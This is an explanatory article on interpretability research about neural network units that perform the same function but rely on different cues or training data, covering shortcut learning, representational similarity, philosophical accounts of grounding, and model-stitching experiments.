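# Functionally equivalent but differently grounded units in neural networks trained on different data

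## What it means for two units to share a function but not a grounding

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It is made of many small calculators called units, or neurons. Two networks that learned from different examples can each contain a unit that does the same job, although the units learned it through different cues or different things in the world. For example, a unit that picks out cows in photographs may rely on the animal's outline in one network and on the grass under it in another. An observer could not tell these two units apart by their responses as long as every cow stands on grass.

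Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what goes on inside networks. Much of it consists of finding the inputs that activate a neuron and then naming the neuron, and "cow detector" would seem a fine name for either of the two units. It therefore matters to the field whether such pairs arise in real networks, how often they do, and what a researcher can conclude about what a neuron stands for by examining that neuron.

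There is some reason to expect shared functions to be common. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the universality hypothesis, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They offered it as speculation, but they found neurons that detect curves in every non-trivial vision network they had examined carefully. If separately trained networks do converge on the same units, then units with the same function but different training histories are normal. Only experiments can show how many of them also differ in their cues.

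### Units, layers and training

A network's units sit in layers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the process, each input unit sends its activation, a number, to the hidden units it connects to. Each hidden unit works out its own activation from what it receives and passes that on, until the signal reaches the output units. Every connection has a weight, which can be positive or negative, and a negative weight means that activity in the sending unit holds the receiving unit down. Written out, a unit with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on computes

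activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where the w's are weights, b is a constant and f is some simple function. A common choice for f, the ReLU, leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. In networks for images, "unit" often means a channel, which applies one detector at every position in the picture and so produces a map of numbers.

Training usually starts from random weights. The program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, the network can do the task. People choose the examples and the measure of error, but nobody decides what any particular hidden unit will respond to. The population the examples come from, such as labelled photographs from the internet, is called the training distribution. Researchers usually hold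 back a random part of the same collection for testing, so the test inputs contain the same patterns as the training inputs, including accidental ones.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) distinguishes local representations, in which each unit stands for one thing, from distributed representations, in which a pattern of activity over many units stands for each item and each unit takes part in the patterns for many items. In the paper's example of a distributed representation, no single unit stands for chimpanzees. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, training changes the connections leading out of the units that are active for chimpanzees. The pattern for gorillas is similar, so the network's output for gorillas and onions changes too.

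A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they generated images to excite the neuron, they got eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it isn't detecting some subtle property cats and cars share. A suspected cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more features (properties of the input that the activations track) than it has units. Because of such neurons, researchers often study directions, which are weighted combinations of the units in one layer, instead of single units. A single unit is a direction in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

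### The two sides of a unit's function

A unit's function covers both which inputs activate it and how its activation affects later layers and the output. In their interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a hypothetical neuron in a language model whose activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. They would call it a neuron for blue only if raising or lowering its activation by hand also pushed the model's output towards blue-related things or away from them.

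Finding out what makes a unit fire and how later layers use its output takes separate experiments. To learn what makes the curve detectors in InceptionV1 fire, Olah and colleagues generated images from scratch to excite a unit and found curves in them, as they did in the photographs that excited it most. They also tested the detectors on artificial curves drawn at various angles, and they rotated photographs and saw one detector stop firing as the next in the family started. To learn how later layers use the detectors, they followed the weights forward and found that the detectors feed units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, where one would expect a curve detector to be useful.

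A unit can respond to a property that the network does not use. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks to name an object's shape, texture or colour, then tested how well a simple classifier could read each property off the upper layers. Properties that the task did not require became harder to read than before training, but they mostly stayed readable above chance. A researcher who looked only at what excites the units might therefore report a colour detector in a network that does not use colour for its task.

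When two units belong to different networks, the layers downstream of them differ, so "the same effect" can only mean a similar effect on the output or a similar place in the computation. Any claim that the units share a function also applies only to the inputs on which someone has compared them.

### What "grounding" means

The word has several uses. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, sorted out five of them. Take a system's internal representation of the word "dog":

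- Referential grounding connects it to actual dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory or motor representations within the same system, such as an image of a dog.
- Relational grounding connects it to the representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they use "dog" for the same concept.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of information, for instance a database of facts about dogs.

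The puzzle behind this list comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to more characters, never to the things they refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding, of the five kinds, solves this problem. The other four rely on mental images, neighbouring words, other speakers' concepts or database entries, which are all representations whose own connection to dogs still has to be explained. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues that the problem remains unsolved for language models, but agrees that the referential sense is the relevant one.

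When comparing units, a unit's grounding is what in the training data made it respond as it does and, through that data, what it is connected to in the world. For example, a unit that responds to dogs in an image network might be connected to them through light that a camera recorded as pixels, which then shaped the network's weights during training. In a network trained only on text, the connection runs through people who saw dogs, or heard about them, and wrote something down.

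*The Vector Grounding Problem*, in its journal version (2026), sets two conditions for such a chain to give the unit a meaning. The internal state must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Smoke carries information about fire, but it fails the second condition because no selection process gave it that function. The second condition makes error possible. Evolution selected certain neurons in the visual cortex for detecting edges, so if one of them fires when there is no edge, it has misrepresented something. Coelho Mollo and Millière think training can give a network's internal states functions in the same way.

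In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a unit or a direction, from its content, the condition in the world that it represents. They leave open whether the content depends on the vehicle's inputs, its outputs, the training examples or other vehicles. If only inputs and outputs matter, two units with the same function have the same content, whatever data they were trained on. If the training examples also matter, the contents may differ, a kind of possibility that philosophers explore with the Twin Earth thought experiment. One can describe a unit's grounding, in the sense of its causes, without taking a side on this question.

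### Differences an experiment can find, and differences it cannot

Units that share a function can differ in grounding in two ways. The first is a cue difference, where the units respond alike to the inputs tested but use different properties of those inputs, so they would respond differently to some other input. The second is a history-only difference, where the units respond alike to every possible input and differ only in their training data.

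*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were always at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore solve the task by using shape, the number of white pixels, or location. All three rules give the right answer on new pictures from the same source, so testing on those pictures cannot show which rule the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between object and location, the network dropped to random guessing, so it had been using location. A network that counted white pixels would similarly have failed on pictures with randomised sizes.

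The data did not force that choice of cue. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors all over the image, could not have taken the shortcut. Two networks trained on identical pictures can therefore rely on different cues, and different training data add more ways for this to happen. Cue differences also appear outside toy examples. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital system, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. On scans from the familiar hospitals, its output would have looked much like that of a classifier that had learned something about lungs.

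People who argue about what vision networks detect often have trouble with this kind of case. Olah and colleagues complain that there is no clear language for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and an object detector. The two respond to different cues, so researchers can find out which one a network has by presenting the texture without the object and the object without the texture.

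If two units differ only in their training history, no test of their behaviour can distinguish them. Suppose one network learns from photographs of lemons, and another from photographs of wax lemons that look exactly like real ones in every photograph. Suppose also that both networks end up with a unit that responds identically to every image and has the same effects downstream. The units differ only in whether real or wax lemons shaped them, and no image or intervention on their activations will reveal that difference. Finding out which is which requires looking up where the training photographs came from.

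An experiment can show that two units use different cues by finding a single input that separates them. Proving that they use the same cue is much harder, because it requires testing every possible input. Some of the inputs that Hermann and Lampinen used were strings of 32 zeros and ones. There are about 4.3 billion such strings, few enough for a computer to run a small network on all of them. They also used images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers per image, and there are far too many possible images of that size to test. A researcher who finds no difference between two units on realistic inputs therefore cannot tell whether they use the same cue or whether the tests missed an image that would separate them. Units that respond identically to every input and differ only in their training history are probably rare, since separately trained networks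 will hardly ever agree on every input. Such units are mainly of interest as a test of theories about meaning.

### How much the test inputs decide

A small calculation shows how much the inputs affect whether two units appear the same. Suppose unit A outputs 1 when a picture contains a triangle and 0 otherwise, while unit B outputs 1 when the object is red and 0 otherwise. Half of the test pictures contain a triangle, and half contain a red object. Shape and colour agree when the object is either a red triangle or neither red nor a triangle, and p is the fraction of pictures on which they agree.

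The correlation between the two activations is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Each unit is on half the time, so each has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/2. Since both are on equally often, both are on for a fraction p/2 of the pictures and both are off for another p/2. The average of A times B is therefore p/2, and the covariance is p/2 − 1/4. Dividing by 1/4, the product of the standard deviations, gives a correlation of 2p − 1.

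| Agreement of shape and colour (p) | Pictures in 100 on which A and B differ | Correlation (2p − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 |

A and B are the same two units in every row, one detecting triangles and the other detecting red things. Only the pictures change, yet the correlation between the units ranges from perfect to zero. The row for 0.95 is perhaps the most misleading, because many people would take its correlation of 0.9 for a match. If they looked at only twenty random pictures, the chance that the two units agreed on all of them would be more than a third (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36).

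When two units come from networks with different training data, there is no neutral set of pictures for comparing them. Suppose every triangle in the first network's training pictures was red and nothing else was, while the second network's pictures mixed shapes and colours freely. A researcher comparing A and B would find a correlation of 1 on the first collection and 0 on the second. Both results are correct for the pictures used. To find out which cues the units use, the researcher needs pictures in which shape and colour vary separately, whether or not both networks were trained on such pictures.

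Hermann and Lampinen built image sets in which the correlation between shape and colour can be adjusted. Each image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They paired each shape with a colour and set the probability c that an object has its partner colour anywhere from 0.1, at which shape and colour are unrelated, to 1. With ten equally common shapes and colours, the correlation between a perfect triangle unit and a perfect unit for the triangle's partner colour would be (10c − 1)/9, so a c of one half yields 0.44. When they set c to 1 and trained networks to give a label that shape and colour predicted equally well, colour was far easier to decode from the trained layers than shape.

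Scores that compare whole layers depend on the inputs too. In representational similarity analysis, a researcher tabulates how similar a layer's responses are for every pair of test inputs, then compares the table with another network's. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that similar inputs tend to produce similar responses even in networks with random weights, so two networks that do entirely different things can get a high score.

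The opposite error is also possible, where networks doing the same thing look different. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes networks that compute whether a sum is odd or even. Two such networks that use different sets of features can look less similar to each other than either does to a network that computes something much simpler.

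*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example that can be checked by hand. The inputs are directions on a circle. Four units have preferred directions 90 degrees apart, and each unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero where the cosine is negative. If all four preferred directions are rotated by the same angle φ, a later layer can still recover the input direction perfectly, provided its weights are rotated too. The rotated units therefore work equally well for any task that treats all directions alike.

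The similarity table does change with φ. For test inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the similarity between the responses to two neighbouring inputs, measured as the sum of the products of the unit activations, is sin φ × cos φ. At φ = 0 each input activates one unit and the similarity is 0. At φ = 45 degrees each input activates two units equally and the similarity is 1/2. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that the choice of test inputs could in principle hide or exaggerate this effect. The individual units also differ. Their preferred directions are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees in one version and 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees in the other, so no unit in the first has an exact counterpart in the second, although both versions carry the same information.

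## Small networks that store the same facts without a common unit

The circle example is a calculation with units chosen to make the point. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, described something similar in two small trained networks. One learned to tell whether sixteen simple sentences about animals are true, and the other learned the same sixteen plus one more. Both correctly classify "Dogs have fur" as true. Ramsey and colleagues could not find a part of either network that stores this fact, or any feature of the units and weights that the two networks share because they both store it.

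They argued that if a certain kind of connectionist model is right about human memory, then beliefs as people ordinarily conceive of them do not exist. (Connectionism is the research programme that models thinking with neural networks.) They took no position on whether such models are right. The networks are worth a close look even for readers who don't care about that conclusion, because the paper prints the codes for all seventeen sentences and anyone can check some of its claims.

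### Networks A and B

Network A has 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. Each sentence is encoded as 16 zeros and ones, eight for the animal and eight for the property. The code for dogs is 11000011 and the code for fur is 00001111, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. Ten of the training sentences are true, such as "Cats have paws", and six are false, such as "Fish have fleas". An output near 1 counts as "true" and an output near 0 as "false". Ramsey and colleagues stopped training once the network's output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network then correctly classified two sentences it had not been trained on, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false).

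Network B has the same design and went through the same training, with "Fish have eggs" as a seventeenth sentence.

These networks are small enough that we can count the parameters that contribute to an answer. Each has 73: 64 weights from the 16 inputs to the 4 hidden units, 4 weights from the hidden units to the output, and 5 biases. Eight inputs are on for "Dogs have fur", so 32 of the 64 first-layer weights contribute. Eight are also on for "Dogs have paws", and six of these are the same, so the two sentences share 24 of their 32 first-layer weights, along with all the output weights and biases. Every weight that contributes to "Dogs have fur" also contributes to other sentences.

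The network also needs hidden units that respond to combinations of animal and property, because a single unit that adds up its weighted inputs can't do the task. Fish have scales and dogs don't, so the code for fish would have to add more to the sum than the code for dogs. But dogs have legs and fish don't, which requires the opposite, and no set of weights satisfies both requirements.

Ramsey and colleagues report that the differences between the two trained networks are "many and widespread". Some of these differences are trivial, because the four hidden units can be arranged in any of 24 orders without changing the network's answers, so the leftmost unit of A has no special relation to the leftmost unit of B. The paper also has no control in which a second network is trained on the same sixteen sentences from a different random start, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes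 from the extra sentence and how much would have appeared anyway.

### From the networks to beliefs

The argument depends on a claim about everyday psychology, which explains people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires. According to this claim, which Ramsey and colleagues call propositional modularity, beliefs and desires are "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in producing other beliefs and desires, and ultimately behaviour.

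States are functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose them one at a time. For example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. States are semantically interpretable if each has a content, such as that the keys are in the refrigerator, and has its effects because of that content. The example for the causal role is Inspector Clouseau, who believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief would be enough to show that the butler is lying about his evening. According to everyday psychology, when Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, there is a fact about which belief he used, and the other may have played no part.

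The philosopher Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, laid out the argument in four steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. The network has no separate, identifiable parts that one can interpret as representing single propositions.
2. Therefore the representation of a particular proposition cannot plausibly play a causal role in the network's computation.
3. Everyday psychology holds that particular beliefs do play causal roles in particular episodes of thought.
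4. Therefore, if the best models of human thinking are networks of this kind, everyday psychology is false.

Network A would be enough for these steps. Ramsey and colleagues use Network B for a further argument about what they call projectable predicates, meaning descriptions that can figure in a law. "Made of copper" is projectable, unlike "in this drawer", because what is true of some copper things, such as that they conduct electricity, tends to be true of the rest. Everyday psychology treats "believes that dogs have fur" as a projectable description of people. Networks A and B both store that dogs have fur, and training on a few more or fewer sentences would produce any number of other networks that do. According to Ramsey and colleagues, these networks share no projectable feature that can be stated in terms of units, weights and activations, and from the network builder's point of view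 they form "a chaotically disjunctive set".

If networks in general can store the same facts without a common unit, a researcher who finds out how one network stores a fact learns nothing about how another does. That is a broad conclusion to draw from inspecting the weights of two networks.

### Four replies

Some critics suggested that the networks might have an unnoticed separate code for each sentence. Similarly, a word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, but someone who knew the system could still erase that sentence without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that discovering such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to the critics to show that one is likely.

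Ramsey and colleagues' table of codes makes it possible to trace one fact partly to particular weights, though they do not discuss this. The code for eggs is 11001000, and every other property code begins with two zeros. Two input units are therefore on only for "Fish have eggs". The usual training rule changes a weight only when the input feeding it is on, so only training on that sentence changed the eight weights leading out of those units. Setting them to zero in Network B would change its output for "Fish have eggs" and leave the other sixteen outputs unchanged. This doesn't show that the eight weights store the whole fact, because the rest of the input also affects the output. Still, they call it senseless to ask which parts of Network B encode the added sentence, and these weights are at least a partial answer. A different code for eggs would have avoided the problem, which does not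 affect "Dogs have fur".

Another suggestion was to look at activations instead of weights. When "Dogs have fur" goes into Network A, the four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and one could treat this pattern as the network's representation of the sentence. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last, whereas the pattern exists only while the sentence is going through the network. A person may have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it until today. Critics then proposed that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that one cannot separate the disposition for one sentence from the disposition for another, so it makes no sense to say that one was causally active and the other was not, as one can say of Clouseau's two beliefs.

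These answers count somewhat against a theory of belief. They matter much less for comparing two networks, because a representation in one network can have a counterpart in the other even if it doesn't persist after the input.

Egan accepted that many networks lack separate parts for single propositions, but denied that this makes the representations causally idle. A state spread over many units can still have effects, and Ramsey and colleagues gave no argument that it can't. She compared such a state to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics although the chemical structure that realises it may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, argued instead that everyday psychology doesn't treat beliefs as so separate. Egan also gave an example of this, in which someone who forgets that he unplugged the phone has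 also forgotten that he unplugged something.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offered a network as a counterexample. They took the core of the argument to be that if several representations share the same nodes and connections, then whenever one is active, the others must be too. According to Egan, one can add or delete a single representation in their network even though it is spread over the network.

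A unit that adds up its weighted inputs can store two facts in the same two weights. If the weights are 3 and 1, the input (1, 1) gives 4 and the input (1, −1) gives 2, and both weights contribute to both answers. The weights can be written as the sum of (2, 2) and (1, −1). The first part produces the answer to (1, 1) and the second produces the answer to (1, −1). The second part contributes 1 − 1 = 0 when the input is (1, 1), so subtracting it removes the second fact without affecting the first. Both weights change by 1, to 2 and 2, and the unit still gives 4 for (1, 1) but now gives 0 for (1, −1).

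This works because the two inputs are at right angles. In Network A, "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" share most of their active inputs, and the hidden units do more than add, so a clean separation isn't guaranteed. One of the three original authors also rejected the counterexample, arguing that the features of Forster and Saidel's network that act separately are not truly distributed, and that the distributed ones do not really act separately. In the two-weight case, one could say that the real vehicles are the two directions, each of which is a single thing. He was more inclined to agree with his critics on projectability, the part of the argument that compares networks, and he offered a revised version of that claim.

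Later work on directions adds support to the suggestion of an unnoticed code. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network trained on a task with two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple program would check whether each pair matches, then compare the two results. To test whether the network does this, the researchers ran it on one input, copied part of its hidden activity into a run on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the program predicts. They found no exact match with the program when they copied whole units, but they found a perfect one when they let the method search for directions. The network carries out the program's computation, but no single unit holds the intermediate results.

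The animal sentences have a similar form, since a sentence is true when the kind of animal and the kind of property go together. Networks A and B could share a direction that separates mammals from fish, and reading the weights one by one would not reveal it. This shared direction would not represent the single fact that dogs have fur, so it would not support propositional modularity.

However, the search for directions needs limits. If the method can use any nonlinear transformation, then under fairly weak assumptions it can match every network perfectly to every algorithm, so a match provides no information about the network.

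### Comparing distances instead of units

The philosopher Paul Churchland had a different idea of what two networks, or two brains, might have in common. He treated a layer's activations as coordinates, so each input is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and he took nearness in that space to be similarity of meaning. In his sketch of such a space for faces, two faces that look alike are close together. The sketch has three dimensions, though he thought the real number was at least twenty.

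Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that this only moves the problem. If two concepts are similar when they have similar positions in the same space, we still need to explain when two people have the same space. It seems that the dimensions would have to mean the same for both people, but sameness of meaning was what needed explaining. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, illustrate this with two people's concepts of Nebraska. One person knows that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara. The other has never heard of Guadalajara, so that person's space lacks the dimension. The theory has no rule for comparing positions across spaces with different dimensions.

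Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied with a measurement, and published a longer version in 2000. They granted that a point gets its meaning from its relations to other points, and proposed to compare those relations directly:

1. Run the same m inputs through both networks and record the hidden activations for each.
2. In each network, compute the straight-line distance between the activation patterns for every pair of inputs. This gives m(m − 1)/2 distances per network.
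3. Correlate the two lists of distances.

The result stays the same if one shifts, rotates, mirrors or uniformly rescales either space, and the networks may have different numbers of units. Here is a made-up case with three inputs:

| Input | Network X (2 units) | Network Y (3 units) |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0, 0 | 0, 8, 0 |
| yellow | 3, 0 | 6, 14, 3 |
| blue | 0, 4 | 4, 0, 8 |

In X the distances are 3 from red to yellow, 4 from red to blue and 5 from yellow to blue. In Y they are 9, 12 and 15. Each distance in Y is three times the one in X, so the correlation is exactly 1. But the first unit of X is on only for yellow, and Y has no unit like that. A correlation of 1 therefore doesn't imply that any unit in one network has a matching unit in the other.

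Laakso and Cottrell trained their networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The raw data were light measurements at 5-nanometre intervals across the visible spectrum. They presented the samples to the networks in four codes, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. The "real" code gave twelve of the measurements as numbers between 0 and 1. The binary code wrote each of the twelve as eight binary digits, and the Gaussian code spread each over five units. The sequential code replaced the measurements with the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, with one input unit per digit. The networks could still learn from this because the list was sorted by colour, starting with 115 reds and then 120 yellows.

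The first experiment used five networks for each code, each with three hidden units and different random starting weights. The second experiment used only the real code, now with all 61 measurements, and a variation of the sequential code. Its networks had between one and ten hidden units, and those with one or two failed to learn the task.

| Networks compared | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|
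| Same code, 3 hidden units, different random starts | above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and Gaussian codes with one another | above 0.8 |
| Sequential code with the other three | somewhat lower |
| Same code, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.934 on average, for either code |
| Real code with sequential code, second experiment | about 0.3 |

The number of hidden units made little difference. The hidden layers also hadn't simply copied their inputs, since in the second experiment the distances between hidden-layer patterns correlated with the distances between input patterns at only 0.23 for the real code and 0.33 for the sequential one. This is a successful reply to the complaint that nobody could compare spaces with different dimensions.

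The agreement across "species" is less impressive than it looks because three of the four input codes were already similar. The distances between inputs in the real and Gaussian codes had a correlation close to 1, and the binary code correlated with both at about 0.6. Only the sequential code was really different. A network trained on it learned to name colours from places in a list, while one trained on the real code learned to name them from light, so the two are a good example of one function with two groundings. Their geometries matched fairly well in the first experiment and poorly in the second. Laakso and Cottrell attribute the drop mostly to shorter training. This is plausible, because longer training pulls samples of the same colour together whatever the input code. If two networks each map all the samples of a colour to one point, and the five points are equally far apart (which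 takes at least four hidden units), then all distances within a colour are zero and all distances between colours are equal. The correlation between the two networks' distances is then exactly 1, even if one network names colours from light and the other from list positions.

### What matching distances leave open

In their 1999 reply, Fodor and Lepore accused Churchland of confusing neural space, in which each dimension is a neuron, with semantic space, in which each dimension is a property, such as the width of a nose. They argued that a method for matching brain states across brains with different numbers of neurons cannot be assumed to match meanings unless someone shows that matching states have the same meaning.

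Part of their reply is aimed at Churchland's account of the method, which requires a smaller space to fit inside a larger one. Laakso and Cottrell's procedure doesn't require this, but one of the examples applies to units in any network. In it, a pattern of activity in a small group of neurons has the function of making an animal flee. If the same neurons, wired to one another as before, were part of a larger brain, the pattern might no longer cause flight, or have any effect, because its effects depend on what the neurons now connect to. The distances between patterns within the group could still be exactly the same in both brains.

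Fodor and Lepore also asked where the dimensions get their meaning. They understood Churchland to say that it comes from causal relations to the world, so a dimension means redness because red things affect it. They then asked why the concept of a dog shouldn't also get its meaning directly from dogs, rather than from its position in a space. On that view, the light network and the list network could have identical geometry and still represent different things.

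Researchers widely use representational similarity analysis, which works much like Laakso and Cottrell's method, to compare image networks with human and monkey brains. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed that a high score can mislead researchers about mechanism. They found that systems which use different features of the input can score high when those features vary together in the test inputs, which they call a mimic effect.

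Distances between activations can mislead even more easily than the correlations between single units discussed earlier. Suppose one network responds only to an object's size and another only to its brightness. Three test images have sizes 1, 2 and 3 and brightnesses 3, 2 and 1. One activation rises as the other falls, so their correlation is −1. But in both networks the second image is 1 away from each of the others, and the first and third are 2 apart, so the distances correlate perfectly. If the brightnesses are 2, 3 and 1 instead, the correlation of the distances falls to −0.5.

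Better statistics alone won't remove this problem. Many already exist, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls the literature "hopelessly replete with competing methods". Separating the cues in the test inputs helps, and so does checking whether one network can use the other's activations, as in stitching.

Networks trained on the same task can differ a good deal even when the cues are held fixed, and an experiment much larger than the 1990 one has measured how much. For *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues at Harvard University's Kempner Institute trained 3,400 recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves so that earlier inputs affect how they handle later ones. The four tasks were holding bits in memory, producing sine waves, comparing two signals across a delay, and keeping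 track of position from movements. They use "solution degeneracy" to mean the variety among networks that solve the same task about equally well, and they measured it in the networks' behaviour under conditions unlike those of training, in how activity unfolds over time, and in the weights.

Harder tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their weights less alike. Larger networks and networks trained with a penalty favouring simpler weights were more alike on all three measures. Comparing weights, as Ramsey and colleagues did, can therefore overstate how much networks differ in their activity. Networks A and B were also tiny and had an easy task, so if the findings carry over from recurrent networks, we should expect little agreement in their activity either.

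## Networks that sort the same images by colour or by shape

Distances and correlations compare two networks' activations, while stitching feeds one network's activations into the other. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015, when they joined a network trained on scenes to one trained on objects, among other pairs. Researchers then widely took a successful join as a sign that the two networks hold similar information. Three researchers at the University of Southampton tested this in 2025 by joining networks that sort images by background colour to networks that sort them by the shape of a digit, and the joins worked at every layer they tried.

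### How stitching works

The version that most later work follows comes from Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*:

1. Train two networks, the sender and the receiver, and then freeze their weights.
2. Cut both at the same depth. Keep the sender's layers before the cut and the receiver's layers after it.
3. Put a small joining layer in between. For image networks this is usually a 1×1 convolution, which computes each channel for the receiver as a weighted sum of the sender's channels at the same position in the picture.
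4. Run training images through the combined network and adjust only the joining layer until the errors stop falling.
5. Compare the combined network's accuracy on test images with that of the intact receiver.

The stitching penalty is the combined network's error minus the intact receiver's error. If the receiver gets 6% of the images wrong and the combined network gets 8% wrong, the penalty is 2 percentage points. A penalty near or below zero means the two networks are compatible at that cut.

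The joining layer has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues joined a network with random weights to a trained one. Accuracy fell sharply, especially when the networks were joined at a late layer.

Trained networks did much better. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, two networks trained from different random starts could swap early layers, wherever the cut was made, with at most about 3 points of extra error. Networks trained on separate halves of the data gave a similar result. The first half of the layers in a sender trained only to tell animals from objects worked as well as those in one trained on all ten classes. Bansal and colleagues called this the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after Tolstoy's line about happy families, because all successful networks end up with roughly the same internals.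 They argued that networks with "very different internal representations" would fail the test.

If the joining layer is too simple to do the task, the sender's activations must already contain the information the receiver uses. But the networks in each pair were trained on the same kind of photographs, so both could use any accidental cue in them. The experiments could not show what happens when the cues differ.

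### Coloured digits

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, made the cues differ on purpose. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and produced four sets of coloured images:

| Dataset | Digit in the image | Background colour | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | yes | matches the digit (0 on red, 1 on green, and so on) | digit or colour, which agree |
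| Digit | yes | random | the digit |
| Colour | yes, at random | yes | the colour |
| Colour-Only | none | yes | the colour |

They varied each colour by a random 10% so that networks could not rely on exact pixel values. Then they trained networks on each dataset using ResNet-18, a common 18-layer design for images. A network trained on Digit has to use something about the digit, since the colour is useless there, and a network trained on Colour has to use the colour.

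The joining layer learned from Correlated images, on which both cues give the right answer. This puts the experimenter in the usual position of someone who has two networks and one dataset, and doesn't know which cue either network uses. Smith and colleagues cut the networks at five points, before each of the four main blocks and before the final classifier. At all five, every sender they tried, including the colour-trained ones, gave the Digit receiver a higher accuracy than it had on its own. These are the averages over five training runs for the earliest cut:

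| Network | Accuracy alone | As sender, with Digit as receiver | As receiver, with Digit as sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Digit | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Colour | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Colour-Only | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

Bansal and colleagues had also used stitching to rank networks, on the reasoning that if a sender improves the receiver, its early layers must be better. This gives contradictory rankings in the table, because each network improves the other. The Colour-Only sender raises the Digit network from 97.8% to 99.9%, and the Digit sender raises the Colour-Only network from 68.6% to 98.5%. Joining the Digit network to itself also improves it, so the joining layer must account for some of the improvement. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) therefore uses a network joined to itself as the control.

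Activations inside the receiver gave some evidence that the senders differed. Smith and colleagues measured the rank of the activations (roughly, the number of independent directions in which they vary) after the receiver's first layer. At two of the cuts, the Digit and Correlated senders produced clearly different ranks, a difference that accuracy alone would not have revealed because it was high in every case.

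### Removing the digit

The colour-trained senders might also pass on shape, since every Correlated image contains a digit. Hermann and Lampinen's networks kept traces of properties that their task did not require, and the joining layer might have picked up such traces of the digit's shape.

Smith and colleagues therefore joined Colour-Only senders to receivers trained on ordinary greyscale MNIST, which has no colour to learn. They trained and tested the joining layer on plain coloured squares with no digits, labelling red 0, green 1 and so on. The intact receivers scored 99.0% on greyscale digits, and the combined networks scored 100% on the coloured squares at every cut.

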